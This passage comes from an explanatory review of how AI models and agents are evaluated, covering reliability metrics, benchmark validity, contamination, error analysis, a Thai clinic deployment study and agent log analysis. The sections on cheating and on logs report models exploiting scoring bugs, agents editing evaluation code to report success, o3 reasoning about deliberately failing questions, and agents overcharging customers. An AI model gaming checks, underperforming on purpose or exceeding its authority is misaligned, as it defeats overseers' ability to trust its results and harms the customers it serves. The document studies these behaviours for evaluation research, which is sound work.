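An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84. But its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check, because it never varies. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. This agent's discrimination would be no better than chance.

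Safety has a narrow meaning in this framework, namely how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the violations are. A language model reads the record of each run and rates the violations, which then get a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and they want developers to treat safety as a hard limit instead. Suppose an agent scores 0.90 on each of the other three dimensions and does catastrophic damage in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.90 to 0.92.

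That solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. Choosing between the two agents requires the number of severe violations, which the researchers report for one of their benchmarks.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the tau-bench tasks, leaving out 24 in which others had found errors.

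Each agent attempted every task five times with the model's randomness set as low as its settings allowed. For the robustness tests, another language model wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typing errors. The researchers also changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Agents that solved a task once often failed when they tried it again. On repeated runs they took similar actions but in different orders, and their costs on GAIA were hard to predict. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can reach the same result in more ways.

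Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for deciding which results to accept, so a company that reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have missed many failures.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on tau-bench, and severe violations were rare. A language model produced the ratings, so their accuracy depends on how well it judged the records.

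Rewording the instructions did more damage than tool faults did, which seems surprising at first. A person who asks to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription" has changed nothing that matters, whereas a failed tool is a real obstacle. But the tool test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that creates a fault retries the call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls on which the agent meets an error is therefore

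0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 2.1%

An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter at least one error in about a fifth of its tasks, whereas the rewording affected every task. The experiment shows that rewording is a weakness for some agents, but not that agents cope well with unreliable tools.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how the overall score is calculated. Most models already scored close to 1 for handling tool faults and format changes, so two ninths of the overall score had little room to rise. Another two ninths measure whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which many users don't need. Outcome consistency, probably the most important metric for someone who wants a task done, counts for only one ninth. The results for each metric are therefore more informative than the overall trend.

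The tau-bench figures are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. For an agent like A, repeated runs add no information about which tasks it can do, so the standard error on a success rate of 80% stays at 7.8 points. For an agent like B, it falls to 3.5 points because all 130 runs are independent. Capping the robustness ratio at 1 also distorts the robustness scores, because it keeps chance losses and discards chance gains.

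Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Pan and colleagues cite later fault-injection experiments by Tan and colleagues (2026), in which reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model. Developers have since replaced the models that Rabanser and colleagues compared, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest, but a company can still apply the protocol to its own tasks and current agent.

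### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues agree that measuring reliability would become unnecessary if models reached perfect accuracy, but not before then. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100% confidence.

The sceptic has a stronger case on outcome consistency. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Making agents more capable is therefore a dependable way to make their outcomes more consistent, and at 99% success a separate measure of consistency adds little information.

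The argument doesn't extend to the rest of reliability. A company that gives an agent 100 independent tasks a day, each with a 99% chance of success, will get through only 37% of days without a failure. The harm from failures depends on their severity, which success rates don't measure. The 99% rate also applies only under the test's conditions. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues (2026) in which some groups of agents broke authorisation rules more often when they passed work down longer chains, even when they completed more of the work.

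A different objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes may find a better one. An agent that fails every task also gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That is reasonable, although two companies that choose different weights can no longer compare their overall scores.

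How reliable an agent needs to be depends mostly on how its output is used. If a programmer reviews each suggestion before using it, an assistant that is right 90% of the time can save a lot of work. Rabanser and colleagues would not accept the same success rate from an agent that acts alone and fails unpredictably.

### What standards and the law ask for

Official documents adopt much of the engineering view but set few numerical requirements. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing tests of an AI system around an organisation's own aims, with no list of tests that every system must pass. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October 2026. According to Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*,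 an organisation first sets out its objectives, then builds the evaluation, takes the measurements and finally questions what the results mean.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 has a narrower subject, the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which can produce proofs like the certificates for small input changes.

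Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers have to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum score, so providers will need to argue that their tests are good enough for the intended use.

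These duties do not yet apply, because an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. The amended law, available on EUR-Lex, also requires providers to base their monitoring after release on a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for that plan.

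## The view that a score needs an argument for what it measures

People who hold the measurement view think that whoever reports a score should say what it is supposed to measure and argue, with evidence, that it does so. Engineers similarly have to define failure before they can count it. A language model may get 90% on a medical exam, but a hospital wants to know whether the model gives safe advice, and the score alone doesn't show that.

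This view comes from psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe personality directly, so they can't check a personality test against it. Instead, they developed indirect ways to judge whether a test measures the intended quality, which they call a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that quality. People who test language models for "reasoning" or "safety" can't observe those qualities directly either.

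### From a quality to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. For GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The claim might be that one model reasons better than another.

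Any step in the argument for what a score measures can be wrong. Math word problems also test reading comprehension, and exact matching can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they think treating it as a test of logical reasoning needs more justification.

Evidence of validity takes several forms:

- Content validity is how well the test items cover the subject. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that people take without calculators. Its numbers keep the arithmetic easy, so the results say little about how a model handles large numbers.
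- Predictive validity is how well scores forecast performance elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that models with higher scores on WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous words refer to, were usually also better at questions about people's false beliefs.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same quality. Two benchmarks of whether models refuse harmful requests should rank models similarly.
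- Discriminant validity is weaker agreement with tests of different qualities. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passes this check because its rankings resemble those of similar benchmarks much more than those of reasoning or knowledge benchmarks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

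Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of a conclusion, so the same score can support a modest conclusion but not a bolder one. They ask researchers to state the conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's examples is the conclusion that better ImageNet scores mean progress in classifying images generally. The ImageNet competition counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model could be marked correct for guessing miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. Freiesleben and Zezulka narrow the conclusion to the ranking of models, which held up when the test set was rebuilt.

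### How often developers make the argument

Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Of all the articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

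The reviewers' judgements are measurements too. For a random sample of 46 articles, Bean and colleagues obtained a second review, and average agreement between reviewers was 0.524 on a scale called Brennan–Prediger kappa:

kappa = (share of agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here q is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 corresponds to agreement on 76% of articles. That is enough agreement to conclude that roughly half of the articles offered evidence of validity, but the decimal in 53.4% means very little.

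*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites this review in calling many benchmarks largely useless and misleading. That goes too far, because a benchmark can work well even if its developers never explained why. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### Do benchmarks of the same thing agree?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by subject, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems, leaving 48.

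They then compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

when there are no ties. Like Kendall's τ, ρ runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose that two benchmarks rank five models the same way except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

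Capability benchmarks on the same subject agreed consistently, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks on other capabilities. Summarisation was the exception. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly, and many correlations were near or below zero for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content.

Rankings use only a model's total score, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They borrowed a formula from educational testing that gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty bⱼ:

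P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

For each pair of suitable benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted the 20% of answers they had held back. AUC here is the chance that a right answer got a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. A large gain in AUC from separate abilities suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things.

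| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| Both on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely separated. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did separate, as their developers intended, but they are still related, since models that do better on one usually do worse on the other. A single ability that improves both scores can't explain this pattern, but a general reluctance to answer could.

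The most worrying result is that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ignoring signs, the average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a company could make its model better at reasoning and appear to have made it less biased.

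Scoring methods matter too. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, using a language model as judge was a better predictor of similar model rankings than testing the same subject.

When two benchmarks agree poorly, at least one may fail to measure its stated subject, or both may be valid measures of different things that go by the same name. For example, one bias benchmark might count stereotyped guesses while another compares how politely a model treats different groups, and a model could easily have only one of these faults. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Correlations alone don't show whether a benchmark is invalid or the two measure different things, so somebody has to examine the questions and definitions.

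High agreement between benchmarks is also ambiguous, because a general factor can make scores agree even when the benchmarks test quite different skills. Desai and colleagues did not remove this factor's effect, so their results don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can test the right thing and still have faulty questions. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95%, and blame the models' remaining errors on its answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this explanation on fifteen older benchmarks, mostly using random samples of the questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key, deleted ambiguous or contradictory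 questions, and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Deleted | Answers corrected | Average errors per model before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faults in the benchmark caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP but only 10% on Winograd, so a developer who had dismissed the Winograd errors as noise would have been wrong about most of them. The best model overall, a version of OpenAI's o1, made two errors on the cleaned GSM8K questions and five on the cleaned Winograd ones.

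All these models are from January 2025 or earlier, so their error counts are out of date. More capable models generally made fewer errors even then, and the later o4-mini solved 98% of the school problems in Golsefid's experiment. Models that can settle open conjectures probably make very few mistakes of this kind. But the uncleaned GSM8K sample would be a poor way to confirm this, because a model that answered every sound question correctly would be guaranteed a score of only about 91%, and any higher score would depend on matching faulty answers.

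The cleaned versions may have faults too, because nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with its wrong or doubtful answer. Vendrow and colleagues therefore treat the number of faults they found as a minimum.

### Test items in the training data

A correct answer key doesn't help much if the model learned the answers in training, a problem called contamination. Bean and colleagues expect this to happen even when developers act in good faith. A model may have memorised part of an answer or a closely related question, so a search for exact copies can miss contamination. Developers can also fit their methods to a popular benchmark over several years by keeping whatever raises the score.

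Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers test for contamination and keep some questions private. They also suggest that GSM8K include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that anyone with access to training data can search for.

Another check is to write new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues regard lower scores on new GSM8K-style questions as a likely sign of contamination. But new questions can also be harder, as Długosz and colleagues found for versions with larger numbers. If models trained before the benchmark's publication do equally well on both sets, and newer models do much better on the original set, contamination is the more likely explanation.

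Agents can also come across answers during the test. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. Searching the training data can't reveal this.

### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the models answered that users would not want this, so the exploits did not simply come from misunderstanding the task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list eight recurring flaws that let agents cheat on benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They also built a program that looks for such flaws, and argue that benchmarks should be secure by design.

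Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios for measuring this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

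These figures are a good reason to distrust comparisons on a benchmark that is easy to cheat on. Suppose two agents can each solve half of the tasks honestly, and one also passes 40% of the rest by cheating. It will score 70% and the other 50%, although they are equally capable. The figures don't mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 62.8% of ordinary tasks, since many tasks may offer no easy way to cheat.

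Even a low rate of cheating can matter once a model is in use. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day.

Measured rates of cheating may be too low, because testers count only the cases they detect, often by searching agents' logs. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model for this search and treats its rates as lower bounds.

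### When the model is the instrument

Scientists also use trained models as measuring instruments, for example to infer temperature from other sensors. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two simple models to do this. Both used humidity readings, but each also used chemical sensors that the other did not. On data from a later period, the models performed similarly on standard tests of average error, calibration and robustness to added noise, yet the gap between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

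Suppose, for example, that the true temperature is 0°C in January and 30°C in July. Model A gives 1° and 29°, and Model B gives −1° and 31°. Both models are off by one degree each time, which hardly matters to someone choosing a coat. But a scientist studying the seasons would find a rise of 28° with Model A and 32° with Model B, when the true rise is 30°.

Žliobaitė therefore proposes a further requirement, measurement stability. If m₁ and m₂ are any two models that a training procedure could acceptably have produced, then

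m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c)

for every observation o and every context c in which the measured quantity keeps its meaning. Testing this takes at least two models. It applies the worry about underspecification to measurement.

The experiment used one pair of models, with sensors chosen to demonstrate the effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. An ordinary thermometer could also show where each of these models errs. No comparable instrument exists for checking a model that rates how toxic a comment is, so a systematic disagreement between two equally accurate models may be the best available warning that at least one is flawed. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the models are sound, because both could have the same fault.

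### Is prediction enough?

Žliobaitė accepts that models without measurement stability may still be very useful for prediction. One could similarly defend benchmarks by arguing that a buyer doesn't need a theory of what a score measures if it reliably predicts which model will do a job well.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that uses known benchmark scores to predict the missing ones in a large public table, without first establishing what each benchmark measures. But the method predicts scores on a badly made benchmark just as accurately, and a buyer wants to predict how well a model will do useful work.

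Tests of prediction can also conflict with other evidence of validity. Benchmarks of professional and agent work did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, which suggests that they measure nothing distinct. But three factors predicted scores on these benchmarks slightly better than a single average did, although the average predicted better with tree-based methods, which fitted less well. Zhu recommends running both kinds of test and reporting which one a benchmark has passed.

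Gevers and Daelemans tested whether scores on common-sense benchmarks predict results on other tasks that require similar understanding, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They gave 23 open models four well-known common-sense tests and eight of these other tasks. The common-sense scores helped predict results on tasks about false beliefs and the physical plausibility of stories, even for model families not used to fit the predictions. The scores predicted results on most of the other tasks poorly or inconsistently. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a common-sense test and one of the other tasks.

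Repaired versions of the four benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Three ranked the models much as the originals did. The fourth, a paraphrased WinoGrande, had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. Better questions can make a score more accurate without making it more useful for choosing a model. However, some of the eight tasks were very small, one with only 31 questions, so chance probably weakened some of the correlations.

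A score that predicts real outcomes is enough for a buyer who can check those predictions and whose circumstances stay much the same. If a company has found that a benchmark predicted customer complaints about 20 earlier models, it can reasonably use the score to choose the next one. But if that model has memorised the questions or cheats, its score no longer means what the earlier scores did, and the prediction may fail. A company that understands why the earlier scores predicted complaints is more likely to notice this in time. The company also needs an argument for what complaints measure, since they might fall because the model helps customers or because it is so persuasive that customers miss its mistakes.

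## The view that evaluators must read and observe what models do

The company whose complaints have fallen could find out why by reading some of the conversations. If customers are leaving satisfied with wrong answers, someone who knows the products would probably notice within an afternoon. People who hold the qualitative view think evaluators in general have to read what models produce and watch people use them, because an outcome, such as a complaint or a passed test, doesn't show how or why it came about.

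Observing behaviour matters most when evaluating agents, which may take thousands of steps before they produce anything a benchmark can score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a software bug. The agent gets the same score whether it understood the problem or copied the fix from the project's version history.

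### Sorting errors into categories

Error analysis starts with the model's mistakes. The triage model mislabelled 100 of its 1,000 held-out messages, and one person could read all of those in a day. If there were thousands, the reader would draw a random sample. A sample of 60 errors has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given fault that causes 5% of all errors (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). Some correct answers are worth reading too, because a model can reach the right label for a bad reason.

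The reader first writes a short note on each case, such as "daughter writing" or "text stops mid-sentence", before choosing any categories. Once the notes start to repeat, the reader groups them into categories and writes a codebook that gives each category a definition, a rule for borderline cases and an example. A second person then labels the same cases using only the codebook. Where the two disagree, the definition is often too vague, and they rewrite it. They stop changing the codebook before the final count, and ideally they apply it to cases they did not use to write it.

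Suppose the developers draft their codebook on errors from an earlier version of the triage model and then apply it to the 100 errors.

| Category | Counts if | Does not count if | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else writes | A relative or carer describes the patient | The patient only mentions a relative | 14 |
| Message cut off | The text ends before the main symptom | The patient simply writes briefly | 21 |
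| Symptom played down | The patient names an urgent symptom but calls it minor | The symptom really is minor | 33 |
| Wrong label | A nurse agrees with the model on a second look | The nurse is unsure | 9 |
| Other | No other category fits | | 23 |

The developers still need denominators to calculate error rates. They know that relatives wrote 40 of the messages, but someone would have to count how many of the messages that play down symptoms the model labelled correctly. The score also counted the test's nine wrong labels as errors by the model.

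Codebooks for agents can be very specific. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish two easily confused faults in customer service. They count an instruction error if the agent's last action uses the right tool with a wrong detail, such as the wrong amount, and a tool error if that action uses the wrong tool. For agents that browse the web, they count a tool error if the agent fails at the same action at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

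### Expert review and open-ended probing

Some outputs need a specialist's judgement. In a structured expert review, several experts assess the same outputs on the same form. They work separately, ideally without knowing which system produced each output, and give a reason for each judgement. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software. The study found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, often because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so an evaluator should compare that rate with the rejection rate for human-written fixes.

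In open-ended probing, an evaluator talks to the model without a form or a fixed list of questions and follows up on whatever looks odd. If the model refuses a refund, the evaluator might invent a sad story, claim to be a manager or ask again in a new conversation. It helps to change one thing at a time, keep the full transcript and repeat any surprising result. Probing can quickly show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how common the failure is, since the evaluator was looking for failures and may be unusually good at finding them.

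### A classifier in eleven Thai clinics

Evaluators watch people work to find failures that reading a model's outputs may not reveal, such as those caused by the room, the equipment or the queue of patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google classifier that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

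Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise the eye disease but not judge its severity. Google's classifier was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes.

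Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. At the same time, another study measured the classifier's performance on patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision.

To keep its answers accurate, the classifier rejected photographs below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the classifier rejected more than a fifth of their images. Suppose it had rejected exactly a fifth and classified 90% of the rest correctly. It would then have given correct answers for only 72% of all the images (0.80 × 0.90).

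The rejections also caused problems that accuracy figures don't measure. Patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease, and could lose a day's work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures. The system needed an internet connection, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

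As a result, the team had eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patients' medical records, so that patients travelled only if there was a good reason. The visits also showed that nurses could refer patients with a positive result sooner. Several nurses had hoped to use the system to back up their own readings in front of doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

The classifier seems to have stayed accurate in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The classifier detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy and missed 8.6% of cases, compared with 93.5% and 15.2% for the retina specialists who checked the images. Someone who saw only these figures would have concluded that the system was ready, without learning about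 the problems with lighting or the patients' wasted journeys.

The developers could have counted rejected images without visiting a clinic, but the count alone might have led them to accept worse photographs, which could have caused more wrong diagnoses. By visiting, the researchers learned why the photographs were poor and what a rejection meant for the patient, which suggested a safer remedy. The evidence is still limited to 11 clinics, where Google's own researchers watched nurses who knew they were being observed.

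### What agents' logs can reveal

Evaluators can observe what an agent did by reading its log, the full record of its inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the tools and every layer of instructions. The execution record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the errors it encountered. The outputs include the final answer and how the benchmark graded it.

Kirgis and colleagues use logs to check three inferences people make from a score: that the agent has the ability being tested, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent will act safely. They read hundreds of logs, grouped the problems they found, and compared them with reports from organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The table lists the threats they identified to each inference.

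| Inference at risk | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (score too high) | Looking up answers | Agents found the solutions to hacking exercises in online write-ups |
| | Shortcuts | Agents read the repaired code in a later version of the project |
| | Tampering | Agents edited the evaluation code so that it reported success |
| Ability (score too low) | Deliberate failure | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty |
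| | Barriers in the test environment | Installing missing software raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| | Faulty grading | A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% |
| | Refusals | A model that declines a hacking task gets the same score as one that can't do it |
| Usefulness | Limits of the scaffold | Better scaffolds raised SWE-bench performance by as much as 20% |
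| | Limits on resources | Results on cybersecurity tasks kept improving up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) |
| | Recurring obstacles | Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs stopped web agents |
| | Hidden progress | Agents wrote useful tests of their own code but still failed the whole task |
| | Quality beyond correctness | Maintainers would have turned down half of the passing software fixes |
| Safety | Costly actions | Agents refunded or charged more than twice the correct amount |
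| | Broken rules | Nearly 40% of web agents' successful tasks involved policy violations |
| | Dangerous reasoning | o3 considered underperforming before it answered honestly |

Which category a threat belongs to can depend on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure an agent's general hacking skill, a tight token limit makes the score misleading. If it is meant to measure skill within that limit, the score is sound but may not predict what the agent can do with more tokens. Kirgis and colleagues gathered their examples from many different projects, so the examples show that each problem occurs, but not how often it occurs in a typical benchmark.

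### The logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues looked for such problems on a larger scale. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. For four of the benchmarks, they had the language model GPT-5 read 2,184 logs using Docent, a tool that searches logs for behaviour a researcher describes. They looked for violated instructions, tool errors, barriers in the environment, self-correction, checking of results, and cheating. For each, they refined a simple question into a written decision procedure. For some of the procedures, people then checked samples of the flagged runs.

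The official software for the airline benchmark tau-bench included an agent whose worked examples came from the test itself. The team had used this agent in its own experiment and found the problem in the logs after spending about $1,000 on the runs. It discarded the scores, which left 1,634 logs for the analysis of failures.

In eight cases in the logs from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent came across the answer to its task online. In at least two of them, the agent did not use the answer, so anyone who looked for cheating just by searching for visits to the page would have wrongly accused it. The discarded tau-bench runs still showed how agents behave. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000.

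The next table compares how often some faults appeared in failed and successful runs. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in SciCode, they try to program scientific methods. A SciCode run counts as successful here if the agent solved at least one part of the task.

| Benchmark | Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
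| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| AssistantBench | Met a barrier in the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| CORE-Bench | Met a barrier in the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |
| SciCode | Made a tool error | 97.7% | 100% |

These figures don't establish what caused the failures. Agents broke instructions in two thirds of their failures on AssistantBench, but also in nearly half of their successes, so breaking an instruction often didn't prevent success. The gap for barriers on AssistantBench is very large, but the definition covers only runs that ended without a final answer, which can hardly succeed. Tool errors occurred in almost every SciCode run, so they don't explain which runs succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues add that removing one error might only expose the next. To test this, they would have had to save the agent's state at each error, correct the error and let the run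 continue, which they lacked the resources to do.

Some people would object that only outcomes matter. On this view, finding an unexpected shortcut is a skill, and separate tests can look for harmful actions. This argument is good when someone can check the result completely and the method does no damage. A computer-checked proof, for example, is correct however the model found it. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and a success that depends on a leaked answer doesn't help predict that. The objection is weaker still for agents that can spend money. On AssistantBench, an agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details, though no buyer would consider those failures equal.

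### Four principles for reading logs

To avoid such misreadings, Kirgis and colleagues recommend four principles.

1. Decide which inference the analysis is meant to check, because this determines what kind of mistake matters most. An evaluator looking for agents that delete databases will find few cases and can check each by hand, so the search should be broad enough to miss none. An evaluator who wants to know whether some habit goes with success has to worry about false alarms as well as misses.
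2. Confirm that the logs contain everything the question requires. Nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing all the instructions it received, or relate a habit to success without the result of each task.
3. Write a rubric, a decision procedure in plain language, and check its labels against people's. The evaluator starts with a general question, reads some logs, and narrows the question until it states exactly what counts. People then check a balanced set of labels on logs that played no part in writing the rubric.
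4. Measure how the labels relate to the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happens in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score.

For the last step, an evaluator can compute a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(success | behaviour present) / P(success | behaviour absent)

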